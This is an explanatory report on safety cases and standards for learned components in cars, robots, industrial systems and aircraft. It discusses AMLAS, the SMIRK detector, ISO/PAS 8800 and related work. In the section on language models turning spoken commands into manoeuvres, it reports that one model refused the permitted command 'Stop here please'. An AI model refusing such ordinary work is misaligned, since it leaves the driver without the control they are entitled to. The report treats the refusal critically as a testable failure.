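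Some tools can handle larger changes, such as uniform brightening or small rotations, because a short formula describes each of these changes. Nobody has an exact formula for snow, but a developer can train a generator to add snow to images and prove something about its output. That proof covers only the generated snow, which may differ from real snow.

ACAS Xu avoids this difficulty because its inputs are already distances, angles and speeds, so engineers can write down what "straight ahead and approaching" means. The proofs assume that other equipment has detected the aircraft and measured these values correctly, whereas a pedestrian detector has to do that work itself.

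## Building a safety case for a learned component

Developers write a safety case to explain how test results and proofs relate to a system's hazards, because these results do not by themselves show that the system is acceptably safe. A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that may be true or false, such as "the detector misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres". Evidence is something an assessor can inspect, such as a test report. An argument explains why evidence or smaller claims are enough to support a larger claim.

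Suppose developers claim that a braking system is safe enough for country roads. They might argue that it has only two serious hazards, missed pedestrians and ghost braking, and make a separate claim about each. Their evidence on missed pedestrians would be the miss rate from a test. But the test supports the claim only if its images resemble those the camera will capture on the road, so the developers must also claim this resemblance and find evidence for it.

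Engineers often draw the whole structure as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, which has different symbols for claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions. The tree makes unsupported claims easy to see. However, *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* points out that the notation gives little help in judging whether the evidence is good enough. Developers sometimes draw the tree only to document decisions they have already made.

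Experts do not yet agree on which techniques make a learned component safe, and many of the techniques in ISO 26262 do not apply to neural networks. A checklist of techniques would be simpler than a safety case, but it depends on such agreement. A developer could satisfy a checklist item by measuring how many of a network's neurons the tests activate, even if the measurement did nothing to reduce the risk. In a safety case, the developer has to explain what the measurement shows, and an assessor can reject the explanation. Adler and Klaes cite NASA researchers who consider assurance cases, the broader family that includes safety cases, the most suitable method for increasingly autonomous systems.

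### The six stages of AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson et al., 2021) describes how to build the safety case for a single learned component. The method, developed at the University of York, has six stages, each with a template argument that developers complete with their own claims and evidence.

| Stage | What goes in | What developers produce | What they claim |
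|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the whole system; descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component | Safety requirements for the component | The component meets its share of the system's requirements in the stated surroundings |
| 2. Safety requirements | The component's requirements | Measurable requirements for the model, and a review of them | The new requirements capture what the system needs, and the model meets them |
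| 3. Data | The model's requirements | Data requirements, three data sets, a log and the results of data checks | The data are good enough for training and testing such a model |
| 4. Training | The model's requirements, development data and internal test data | The model, a log of design decisions and internal test results | The developers chose and trained the model appropriately, and it passes their tests |
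| 5. Verification | The model, its requirements and data the developers have not seen | Verification results and a log | The model meets every requirement on new inputs, and the check was independent |
| 6. Deployment | The model, the system's requirements and descriptions, and realistic scenarios | Integration test results and a log of expected errors | The system meets its requirements with the model installed, and will continue to do so in use |

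Developers can return to an earlier stage at any time. For example, if tests show that a detector often fails in bright sunlight, they may have to collect more images taken in sunlight and retrain it.

The requirements from the first stage do not mention machine learning. For example, a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify the pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct positions. If a radar or an attentive driver is available as a backup, the requirements for the component can be less strict. The method assumes that the requirements for the whole system are correct, so a hazard that engineers overlooked in them will also be missing from the component's safety case.

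In the second stage, developers make these requirements measurable. For the crossing, they might require that the box the detector draws around a pedestrian be no more than 10% larger than necessary. The measurements have to reflect danger as well as accuracy, since misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 mph is more dangerous than misreading it as 30 mph.

Hawkins and colleagues concede that data alone cannot guarantee a safe model, so in the third stage developers claim only that the data make one possible. The images can omit some combinations of conditions if the developers identify the gaps and explain why they do not matter. The people who collect the verification data try to make the model fail, and they keep the data from the developers, who could otherwise train the model to pass on those images without correcting the wider weakness.

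The last stage deals with the errors that remain. Pedestrians do not suddenly disappear, so a car can keep tracking one the detector misses for a few images. The car also has to check the assumptions behind the safety case while it drives. For example, if the developers assumed daylight, the car could measure the light level and return control to the driver at dusk.

### SMIRK's safety case

Borg and colleagues applied AMLAS to SMIRK and believe theirs is the first complete published application by people who did not develop the method. SMIRK ran only in a simulator, so its safety case tests the method but provides no evidence that any real car is safe. Its operational design domain is also very small, with the sun always overhead and a single pedestrian who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed.

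The developers scripted 616 scenes for each of the eight simulated human figures, with different speeds, directions and distances, and the simulator supplied the images and labels. They scripted another 100 scenes in which a sphere, cube, cone, pyramid or cylinder crosses the road, to test whether SMIRK would brake for things that are not people.

The detector is YOLOv5s, a freely available type of network with about 7.5 million parameters, which the developers trained from scratch. The anomaly check uses a second network, an autoencoder, which compresses the part of the image around a detected object by about 97% and then reconstructs it. Because the autoencoder learned from the training images, it tends to reconstruct unfamiliar objects badly, and SMIRK permanently rejects an object if the reconstruction differs too much from the original. The check is so unreliable at close range that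 the developers switched it off for objects within 10 metres.

Engineers who had not worked on the detector then tested it on figures that were not in its training data:

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with anomaly check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False alarms per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
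| Five-image sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The first row understates the detector's success because the calculation divides by all the images, including those without a pedestrian. The detector easily met two other requirements. It had to locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres, and its largest error was 13 centimetres. It also had to process at least ten images a second, and the slowest image took about a twentieth of a second.

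The detector alone raises too many false alarms. The anomaly check corrects this, and it rejected every cube and pyramid in the test, but it also rejects real pedestrians. According to the published tables, it caused 2,762 extra misses across all distances, and 2,546 of them were images of the construction worker. Nobody in the training images was dressed for construction work, which may be why the check rejected him. The averages also hide a weakness at the edge of the camera's view, where the detector and anomaly check together missed 22% of pedestrians who were partly outside the image.

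The last row of the table shows an inconsistency in the safety case. The requirement allows at most 1% of sequences to contain two or more misses, but the test reports use a limit of 3%. The result of 2.3% is therefore within the test limit but does not meet the requirement. Borg and colleagues nevertheless report that the independent verification found all requirements met.

They also tested the whole system in 25 pedestrian scenarios, which covered every pair of conditions from the 2,430 possible combinations. SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a woman ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and it hit her at almost its full speed of 16 m/s. In the other, the car slowed from 11 m/s to about 3 m/s before the impact. Both counted as passes because the test required only that the car start braking. SMIRK never braked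 for a geometric shape.

Of the 34 items in the finished safety case, six are the templates from York and six are the completed arguments. The other 22 are descriptions, requirements, data sets, logs, test results and the model itself. Borg and colleagues found that AMLAS combined well with ISO 21448, which they used to analyse the whole system, but several parts of the work were harder than they had expected:

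- Nothing appears in a simulator unless somebody scripts it, so the detector saw very few things that were not pedestrians. It learned to tell people from simple shapes only after the developers added cylinders to the training images.
- The team had to learn what counts as an error. If the detector's box overlaps the correct one too little, the result is a false alarm, even though the detector has found a real person and braking would be right.
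- The anomaly check failed when it examined the whole image, because the familiar background outweighed the strange object.
- Companies did not want their names on anything that might suggest legal liability. The project therefore removed most records of who had contributed what, which Borg and colleagues accept as a threat to the validity of their work.

### From one component to the whole vehicle

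UL 4600, the American standard for autonomous vehicles, requires a safety case for the vehicle as a whole. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), also includes long lists of prompts to remind writers of topics they might leave out. The standard covers maintenance, for example, and the vehicle's effect on people who are not operating it. Using a checklist this way is more modest than using it to prescribe techniques. The prompts can help writers catch omissions that experts already know about, but a writer could respond to every prompt and still produce a weak argument. The third and current edition, from March 2023, added self-driving trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

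The University of York also has SACE, an eight-stage method for whole autonomous systems. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) explains that developers using SACE derive safety requirements by analysing the system in its environment, a step that AMLAS assumes is already complete. The railway paper adapts SACE to systems that exist only as concepts, so that a company can judge whether a design is feasible before investing heavily in it.

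### Learning by trial and error

AMLAS is mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before they go into use. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Such a model generates its own training data as it acts, so in the third stage developers write plans for training, internal testing and verification rather than assembling data sets. Many of the data requirements apply instead to the simulator in which the model trains. For example, the simulator has to reproduce real physics accurately and cover the operating conditions.

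The safety requirements also change, because a single steering command is hard to call safe or unsafe, so developers have to assess whole sequences of actions. The example is a simulated delivery vehicle that, in at least 60% of missions, must reach its destination before its energy runs out. It must also spend no more than 20 steps in unsafe zones and have no more than a 10% chance of hitting an obstacle. These two limits can conflict with reaching the destination, and the developers need to know this when they design the reward. Imrie and colleagues advise them not to read much into the reward itself, because it can show whether the model is learning but little about how the vehicle behaves overall.

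### Cars that take instructions

A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes camera images and instructions in ordinary language, and produces driving commands and explanations in words. Accepting instructions introduces a new hazard, because a passenger may tell the car to reverse while somebody is standing behind it. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) proposes two template arguments for cars that use these models, one that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one that it accepts safe ones. Both are necessary, because a car that rejected every instruction would satisfy the first but not the second.

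Each template divides its claim by driving situation, such as overtaking or reversing, because the same instruction can be harmless in one situation and deadly in another. Ordinary hazard analysis considers only what can go wrong, so Yu and colleagues extend it with "safe events", in which the car follows an instruction and the outcome is good. They use the templates to build part of a safety case for SimLingo, a model that drives in the CARLA simulator.

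The work by Yu and colleagues is at an early stage. One of their claims, that SimLingo processes camera information "properly", is too vague to test. They leave ambiguous and malicious instructions for later. Somebody also has to decide which instructions are dangerous in which situations, and the nine situations in their analysis cover only a small part of what a passenger might ask for.

### Criticisms and Assurance 2.0

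Safety cases are well established in some industries. The US Food and Drug Administration asks manufacturers of infusion pumps to submit them. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), which gives this example, also lists common criticisms of safety cases. One is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Developers write a safety case to show that their product is safe, often after spending a lot of money developing it.

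Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method is partly a response to this problem. Its goal is a safety case that no credible new information would overturn. Developers must look for defeaters, which are reasons a claim or a step in the argument might be wrong, and then refute each one or openly accept it as a residual risk. One defeater for SMIRK is that the verification data contained only three human figures, so the good results may not extend to a fourth.

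The method also limits arguments to five kinds of step. Developers can make a claim more specific, replace it with an equivalent or more useful one, divide it into parts, calculate it from other figures, or support it directly with evidence. Side claims justify the steps. To replace "the detector works on the road" with "the detector works in the simulator", SMIRK's developers would need a side claim that the simulator resembles the road closely enough, and an assessor could see at once that they had no evidence for it.

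Defeaters help only if somebody thinks of them. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, co-written by a Wayve employee, objects that Assurance 2.0 has no standard way to ensure that a safety case covers everything. It divides a car's development into requirements, testing and the period after release. In each phase, developers consider people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. This should make omissions less likely, but as with the prompts in UL 4600, nobody can know that the list is complete.

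Critics also object that safety cases handle confidence poorly. Suppose a conclusion depends on ten claims, and an assessor is 95% confident in each. If the doubts are independent, the assessor should be only about 60% confident that all ten are true. If they are related, the figure could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. Assurance 2.0 allows developers to reason with probabilities, but the Warwick researchers still list measuring confidence as one of its limitations.

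Safety cases are also expensive to build. The project behind SMIRK lasted two years and involved six organisations, and it covered one component operating on an empty road. Templates reduce some of the writing, and Yu and colleagues cite studies that use language models to draft safety cases or find defeaters. Neither does much to reduce the cost of collecting data and running tests, which developers may have to repeat whenever they retrain the component.

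An assessor may also be unable to check the evidence. Nobody can follow how 7.5 million parameters produce an answer, and SMIRK's images and labels alone are about 185 gigabytes. A manufacturer may not want to share its data. Hawkins and colleagues address part of the problem by requiring verification that is independent of the developers, with more independence for more critical components. SMIRK's verifiers were independent, yet they applied the 3% limit instead of the 1% in the requirement. Outsiders can find this discrepancy only because Borg and colleagues published the whole safety case.

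## Standards for industrial machinery and road vehicles

To decide whether a safety case is convincing, an assessor usually compares it with a standard. IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 contain few criteria for assessing a learned component, so committees have written a document to supplement each of them. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, builds on IEC 61508 and is meant for industry in general. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, supplements ISO 26262 for road vehicles. Neither is a full international standard. A technical report (TR) is only informative. A publicly available specification (PAS) can contain requirements, but it is an interim document for an industry that cannot wait for a full standard.

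### What TR 5469 covers

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers AI that carries out a safety function, AI that controls equipment guarded by a conventional safety function, and AI that engineers use to develop a safety function. Established functional safety standards do not deal with AI, and some forbid it.

ISO 12100 ranks safety measures in three steps: inherently safe design, guards and protective devices, and information for users. IEC 61508 ranks them in much the same way. TR 5469 deals only with the second step and has no methods for using AI in the other two.

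The report's very broad definition of an AI model includes any "physical, mathematical or otherwise logical representation" of a system or process. Taken literally, this would cover the formula for a car's stopping distance. How much extra work a model needs therefore depends on what the model does and whether existing methods are enough to develop it.

### Usage levels and technology classes

The usage level describes what the AI does. The examples in this table are hypothetical, except the one for level C, which comes from ISO/IEC.

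| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside a safety-related system and can make decisions automatically | A network that stops a machine when it detects a hand |
| A2 | Works inside a safety-related system but cannot make its decisions | A program that reports worn sensors |
| B1 | Helps only with development, but the resulting function can make decisions automatically | A tool that writes control software |
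| B2 | Helps only with development, and the resulting function cannot make decisions automatically | A tool that writes software for a status display |
| C | Is not part of a safety function but can affect it indirectly | A technique that changes how often a safety system has to act |
| D | Is not part of a safety function and is too well separated to affect it | A scheduling program that runs in isolation on the same computer |

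The level does not depend on how bad an accident would be. A network that prevents bruises and one that prevents deaths can both be at A1, so engineers also need an integrity level.

The technology class describes how well existing methods work. Engineers can develop and review a Class I technology entirely with existing functional safety standards. Those standards are only partly sufficient for Class II. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes Class III as technology that existing techniques cannot handle.

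Models based on well-understood science are the easiest to fit into existing standards, because engineers can see whether the model is complete. Where existing standards are not enough, TR 5469 divides the creation and use of the model into three stages. The process is more like making a safety case than following a checklist. For each stage, developers choose the properties the system needs, such as robustness, find methods to achieve them, and set acceptance criteria.

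### Classifying three systems

A driverless factory truck, for example, might brake when a neural network detects a person ahead. The network makes the decision within a safety function, so it is at level A1. It cannot be in Class I, because nobody can completely specify what a person looks like. It might be in Class II if the developers can compensate for this with partial specifications, test data and a monitor. If an assessor thinks no such combination is good enough, the network belongs in Class III.

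A program that looks for faulty sensors on a sealed gas tank could use a simple curve fitted to measurements of pressure and temperature, and report any sensor whose reading is far from the curve. It would be at A2 because it only diagnoses faults, and in Class I because the physics of gases is well enough understood. ISO/IEC warns that such a classification can change with the importance of the diagnosis. The program should be examined much more closely if nothing else would detect a broken pressure sensor.

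The third example comes from Flehmig and colleagues, who designed a warning system for ships that take on compressed hydrogen. If hydrogen leaks into a confined space, one model estimates the leakage rate from early sensor readings, and another forecasts where the gas will spread. Operators can then act before the gas reaches the concentration at which it can burn, about 4% in air. If it reaches that concentration, a conventional controller shuts down the transfer, whatever the AI predicts.

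Flehmig and colleagues put their system at level D because the shutdown works independently of it. Level C seems more accurate, because the warning is meant to make emergency shutdowns rarer, and ISO/IEC's own example of level C is a change in how often a safety system has to act. The difference could matter if reassuring but wrong forecasts led operators to neglect small leaks. A shutdown that fails once in every 1,000 times it has to act would fail ten times as often if it had to act ten times as often.

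TR 5469 suggests three architectures to protect against AI errors. A conventional backup can take over when a detector finds a problem, a supervisor can restrict the AI to safe actions, or several models can vote. The first two closely resemble the simplex pattern and the filter that changes unsafe commands, respectively. Flehmig and colleagues add a human supervisor who can override the AI and a component that checks incoming data. They tested the two models on recorded releases of hydrogen in an open-ended channel, but did not test the whole arrangement on a ship.

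### The successor to TR 5469

ISO and IEC are developing a technical specification, TS 22440, to follow TR 5469. A specification can contain requirements, so assessors could check whether a product complies with it. Part 1 is for requirements, Part 2 for guidance and Part 3 for examples. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, the proposal for Part 2, explains that experts on AI and experts on functional safety are writing the series together, whereas the AI committee prepared TR 5469. The guidance will also cover how security threats can affect safety.

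Part 2 of TS 22440 was registered in May 2024, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 2*. Part 3 had reached the committee draft stage, and comments on it closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. In October 2026, Flehmig and colleagues still described TS 22440 as a draft and knew of no finished standard on the subject.

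### Industrial and humanoid robots

The main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, was revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 the workplace around it. The standard specifies how dependable each safety function must be, and builders use general machinery standards such as ISO 13849 to show that they have achieved this. It has no separate rules for learned functions, so a neural network that slows a robot arm when somebody approaches would have to satisfy the same requirements as a light barrier.

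Many of these functions need ISO 13849 performance level d, which allows less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. That figure applies to hardware, while for software the standard prescribes a careful development process. The methods in this process are meant for hand-written code and suit neural networks no better than those in ISO 26262 do. Builders can avoid this problem by using a certified laser scanner for protection and letting learned software plan movements only within the limits the scanner enforces. In this arrangement, the learned software is at usage level C or D.

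This division is harder to achieve in a humanoid robot. An ordinary robot arm is usually safe once its brakes are on and its power is off, but a two-legged robot without power falls over and may land on someone. It must keep balancing until it sits down or reaches another stable position. If a neural network controls its balance, that network is part of the safety function, at level A1. In 2025, ISO began work on ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. It covers stability and does not address machine learning in general.

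### ISO/PAS 8800

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) applies to mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. It covers dangerous vehicle behaviour caused by random hardware errors, systematic errors or inadequate outputs of the vehicle's AI. ISO 26262 deals with the first two causes and ISO 21448 mainly with the third. Because the 2024 document covers all three, engineers of learned components no longer have to decide which of the other two standards applies to a bad output.

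In this document, an AI model makes inferences or predictions from data "without being completely defined by human knowledge". Nolte and colleagues prefer this definition to the broader ones in other standards. The definition covers everything that learns from data, and older expert systems that draw their own conclusions from a store of facts. It excludes programs that only follow predefined rules, however complicated the rules. The formula for stopping distance, which might count as a model under TR 5469, is not an AI model under this definition.

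ISO/PAS 8800 supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) explains where each standard applies. ISO 26262 still applies to the whole vehicle function and to every conventional part, including a conventional program that prepares data for the model. ISO/PAS 8800 applies to the model and to the AI system that contains it. Engineers also need ISO 21448 if the function relies on complex sensors such as cameras or radar. An annex goes through the gaps that machine learning leaves in ISO 26262.

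The lifecycle follows the V-model, with these main activities:

1. Engineers start an assurance argument, which is the safety case for the AI system.
2. They derive requirements for the AI system from the requirements for the vehicle function.
3. They choose a type of model and protective measures, such as redundancy.
4. They specify, collect and check the data, and record which safety requirement each data requirement serves.
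5. They test the AI system alone and then inside the vehicle function.
6. They analyse the errors they find and trace them to the requirements, the data or the model.
7. After release, they collect data from the road, reassess the argument periodically, and approve the system again if they retrain it.

The order is not strict. If engineers cannot find suitable data or produce enough evidence, they can go back and change the surrounding design, for example by restricting where the car may drive or adding a different kind of sensor. The process has much in common with AMLAS, but ISO devotes a chapter to the period after release.

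The assurance argument can combine numerical targets with reasoning in words. ISO's August 2024 draft includes an example for models that learn from labelled data. The example marks where the writer must justify an assumption, a step in the reasoning or a piece of evidence, much as side claims do in Assurance 2.0.

The two documents adopt different parts of the principles that researchers have proposed:

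| Principle | ISO/IEC TR 5469 | ISO/PAS 8800 |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | Leaves it out | Leaves it mostly to the design of the whole vehicle |
| Monitors, backups and redundancy | Describes three architectures | Gives examples of measures to choose from |
| Suitable data | Discusses data as part of testing | Sets out a separate lifecycle for data sets |
| Safety case | Has no chapter on it | Makes it central |
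| Information for users | Leaves it out | Includes guidance on safe operation and preventing misuse |
| Monitoring after release | Covers it in a short section | Covers it in detail, including retraining |

### From the vehicle to the model

An AI safety property is a quality that an AI system needs in order to be safe, such as robustness. Abbaspour and colleagues, who work for the chip company Qualcomm, show how engineers can turn such properties into requirements. Their example is again the car that allows hands-off driving only on certain roads and must therefore confirm its location in several ways. From this requirement they derive three for its perception software:

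| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Robustness | Accuracy falls by less than 1% when the satellite position is wrong by up to 5 metres, the camera image is poor, or there is light to moderate rain or fog |
| Reliability | At least 99% of classifications are correct, with at most one false classification in ten hours |
| Fairness | Accuracy differs by no more than 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas, or between wet and dry roads |

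A separate hazard analysis adds a runtime check. At least five times a second, the software calculates its confidence that the car is on a permitted road. If this drops below 0.80, the car must begin alerting the driver and slowing down within a tenth of a second.

Abbaspour and colleagues offer these figures only as a proof of concept, and one half of the reliability requirement is much stricter than the other. At five classifications a second, the software makes 180,000 in ten hours. An accuracy of 99% would allow 1,800 wrong classifications in that time, while the other half of the requirement allows one. The two halves would be easier to reconcile if a long run of wrong answers counted as a single false classification, but the requirement does not specify this.

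It is also unclear whether either figure would make the car safe. Abbaspour and colleagues mention a possible target of at most one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres, or 1,000 per million. The car would therefore meet the target only if at most one in 1,000 false classifications led to an undesired event. That depends on how often drivers accept the offer to let go of the wheel, how different the road is from a permitted one, and how quickly drivers notice the error.

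Nolte and colleagues object that ISO/PAS 8800 has no method for this link between model and vehicle. Abbaspour and colleagues propose a loop in which engineers estimate the vehicle's risk in tests and, if it is too high, tighten the model's requirements, for instance by raising the confidence threshold from 0.80 to 0.85. The loop would help, but it needs a reliable estimate of a very low risk, and rare events are difficult to test for. A higher threshold would also interrupt drivers more often on roads where the system works well.

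### A battery-charge estimator

Skoglund and colleagues, from the Swedish research institute RISE, applied ISO/PAS 8800 to a much simpler component, one that estimates the state of charge of an electric car's battery, the percentage of its capacity that is left. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery. The battery can then overheat and, in the worst case, go into thermal runaway, in which the heat sustains itself. Conventional software estimates the charge by adding up the current flowing in and out and measuring the voltage at rest. A neural network can model the battery's complex behaviour better, but engineers cannot inspect how it does so.

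Skoglund and colleagues began by dividing the work between two standards. A neural network estimates the battery's charge and comes under ISO/PAS 8800. A simple monitor uses voltage and temperature to block estimates that could lead to thermal runaway. The monitor is conventional software, so engineers can develop it under ISO 26262 at a high integrity level. They call this arrangement a safety cage and consider it a natural boundary between the two standards. If the monitor cannot catch every dangerous failure, the network must still meet part of the safety requirement.

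Next they treated the estimator as a sensor, because ISO 26262 already lists how sensors fail. A reading can be out of range, wrong by a constant amount, stuck at a plausible value, or oscillating. They assigned each protective measure in the standard to either the monitor or the network. The network had to detect anomalies during operation, give the right output for known test patterns, and respond properly to out-of-range inputs.

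Skoglund and colleagues then tested part of the second task by damaging the network's inputs. Each estimate uses the previous 300 readings of voltage, current and temperature, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The computer stores each reading as 64 bits. In each experiment, they held one bit of one input at 0 or 1 from the start of a discharge. With 62 bits, three inputs and two kinds of fault, there were 372 possible faults. They compared the estimates with those from undamaged data.

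Faults in the voltage caused the largest errors, followed by faults in the current and then the temperature. The effect also depended on how full the battery was. When bit 11 of the voltage was stuck at 1, the estimate changed significantly only when the charge was below about 44%. Stuck-at-1 faults in the current had their largest effects when the charge was above about 73%, and those in the temperature when it was below about 33%. An engineer who tested the network only with a half-full battery could therefore miss serious faults.

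The way computers store numbers explains the pattern and suggests what the monitor should check for. Bit 11 is already 1 for readings between 0.5 and 1, so a fault that holds it at 1 has no effect there. As the battery empties, the scaled voltage falls below 0.5. A reading of 0.4 then becomes 1.6, which a simple range check would detect because no reading should exceed 1. But if bit 3 is stuck at 0, the same reading becomes practically zero, which is within the permitted range. The monitor would then have to detect the sudden jump or compare the reading with another sensor.

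Faults that held bits at 0 distorted the temperature data more than the other data, but those in the temperature data changed the estimate the least. The network apparently gives little weight to temperature, which nobody could have predicted from the inputs alone or read in a specification.

The case shows how an assessor could divide the evidence, but it is far from a complete safety case. Skoglund and colleagues left testing the monitor for later, although the whole design depends on it. The monitor also relies on voltage, the input whose faults caused the most error in the network's estimates. If the monitor and the network read the same voltage sensor, one fault could cause a bad estimate and prevent the monitor from blocking it.

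A further weakness is that the data came from a single type of battery cell, and the network's training set contained only six discharge cycles. The network was never trained on charging, which is when overcharging happens. Skoglund and colleagues believe their results also illustrate what would happen during charging, and for a stuck bit that is plausible. The data would still not meet the requirement in ISO/PAS 8800 that data cover the conditions of use. Skoglund and colleagues also set no limit on the estimate's error, so an assessor would have nothing to compare the measured errors with.

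### Language models that take driving commands

ISO/PAS 8800 covers value alignment, meaning that an AI system behaves in accordance with human values and intentions. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, object that ISO/PAS 8800 gives value alignment only a few short sections. They are concerned with large language models that turn a driver's spoken instructions into manoeuvres.

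The document suggests five methods: adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour; robustness testing; an ethical framework; specifying values; and reward modelling, which trains a model to prefer certain answers. A carmaker that buys a finished language model can do the testing itself, but it usually cannot retrain the model and may know little about the original training data. To specify values, it can add written instructions to the model's input, but Feakins and colleagues consider this approach untested in safety-critical uses.

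One study tried four language models in Talk2Drive, an open-source system that transcribes speech and has a model choose one of several prepared driving scripts. Each model was tested on the same 30 spoken commands, ten each for motorways, junctions and parking. The table shows how often each model chose the same script as a simple keyword rule, and how long the whole process took.

| Model | Same choice as the rule | Average time | Longest time |
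|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17 of 30 | 1.8 s | 4.6 s |
| GPT-5.2 | 21 of 30 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 of 30 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 19 of 30 | Over 17 s | 105 s |

Even the fastest average, 1.8 seconds, is slow for a car, which travels about 50 metres in that time at 100 km/h. In 105 seconds it travels almost three kilometres. The middle column measures agreement with the keyword rule rather than correctness, because the rule itself is strange and responds to "Please speed up" by changing to the left lane.

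GPT-3.5 Turbo refused the command "Stop here please" and replied that it could not assist. In another case, the driver asked the car to slow down and move to the right lane. The speech recogniser returned no text, but Claude Opus 4.5 still chose to move to the left lane.

Feakins and colleagues treat the refusal as a failure of value alignment. It also violates the ordinary requirement that the car obey a command to stop, and routine testing would find it. The model that refused was the oldest of the four, and the other three stopped. Addressing the lane change requires even less theory, since a conventional check could reject an empty command. Feakins and colleagues present the errors as proof that such failures can happen, and do not claim to know how common they are.

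Their more general objection, which is harder to answer, is that the lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody can connect safety requirements to the training data. A carmaker cannot do this for a language model that another company trained for general use. It has to rely much more on choosing the right model, testing it in the car and monitoring it. ISO/PAS 8800 gives little guidance on how far these measures can replace control over training.

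### Towards numerical limits

ISO has started to replace the interim document with a series of full international standards. On 7 October 2026, it registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on terminology, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, on requirements that apply to every kind of AI. Later parts are to cover particular methods, such as machine learning, and examples. ISO has also been working on two technical reports since June 2026. One, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, could help with the missing link between models and vehicles. The other will apply ISO/PAS 8800 to practical cases.

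In September 2026, China announced a more specific project, an international standard for AI safety in road vehicles. Chinese and American experts jointly lead the work, with experts from Germany, France, Japan and elsewhere taking part, according to *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (王 [Wang], 2026), a German-language report from Chinese state media. In response to the complaint that existing standards offer only general principles, the new standard is meant to provide measurable indicators of AI safety for automated driving, along with measures for analysis, testing and monitoring.

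Li Bo, a senior researcher at China's institute for automotive standards, cited a limit of one failure per 10,000 operating hours. Engineers would divide this allowance among the AI subsystems for different driving situations. If five subsystems had equal shares and every failure counted toward the limit, each could fail at most once per 50,000 hours.

How safe this limit is depends on what counts as a failure. At an average of 25 miles per hour, one failure every 10,000 hours is one every 250,000 miles. American drivers are involved in about one death every 92 million miles, so if every failure killed somebody, cars that only just met the limit would be roughly 370 times as deadly. The limit makes sense only if most failures are much less severe, or if other parts of the car prevent the harm.

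Manufacturers can test whether a system meets a limit of this size. They would need about 30,000 hours without a failure for 95% confidence, which 100 cars could complete in less than two weeks of continuous driving. But the allowance for each subsystem needs its own definition of failure. A detector running at ten images a second processes 360 million images in 10,000 hours. No existing detector would come close to the limit if missing one pedestrian in one image counted as a failure, but one might meet it if a failure meant missing a pedestrian for so long that the car could no longer stop.

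## Standards for aviation

For all but the least critical aircraft software, DO-178C requires engineers to trace every line of code to a requirement, and every requirement to code and tests. Tracing reveals unimplemented requirements and code that does something no requirement calls for. Engineers cannot trace a neural network's parameters to requirements, because a training algorithm sets the parameters and no engineer can explain what any one of them is for. Regulators and manufacturers have therefore looked for other evidence that could reveal the same problems.

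### Which assumptions fail

The search began in 2019, when two standards organisations, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, set up a joint committee on AI. Its first document was a gap analysis, which has the numbers AIR6988 and ER-022. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) reviews the standards for aircraft systems, software and hardware, and assesses whether they are compatible with machine learning. A later presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), lists three assumptions that fail:

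| Existing standards assume that | With a learned component |
|---|---|
| Engineers work from knowledge, which they write down as requirements and models | Much of the design comes from data |
| People design software that other people can read and audit | People cannot directly understand the trained model |
| Source code traces to what the aircraft has to do | A machine produces the detailed design, and nobody can trace it directly |

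Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who all work for aircraft or avionics manufacturers, describe a related problem with testing in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. DO-178C has engineers measure how much of the code their tests execute. If some code never runs, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may have no legitimate purpose. But a neural network's code mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions, so a single test can reach 100% coverage. Engineers would learn almost nothing from that result, because the network's behaviour depends on its parameters, which the measurement ignores.

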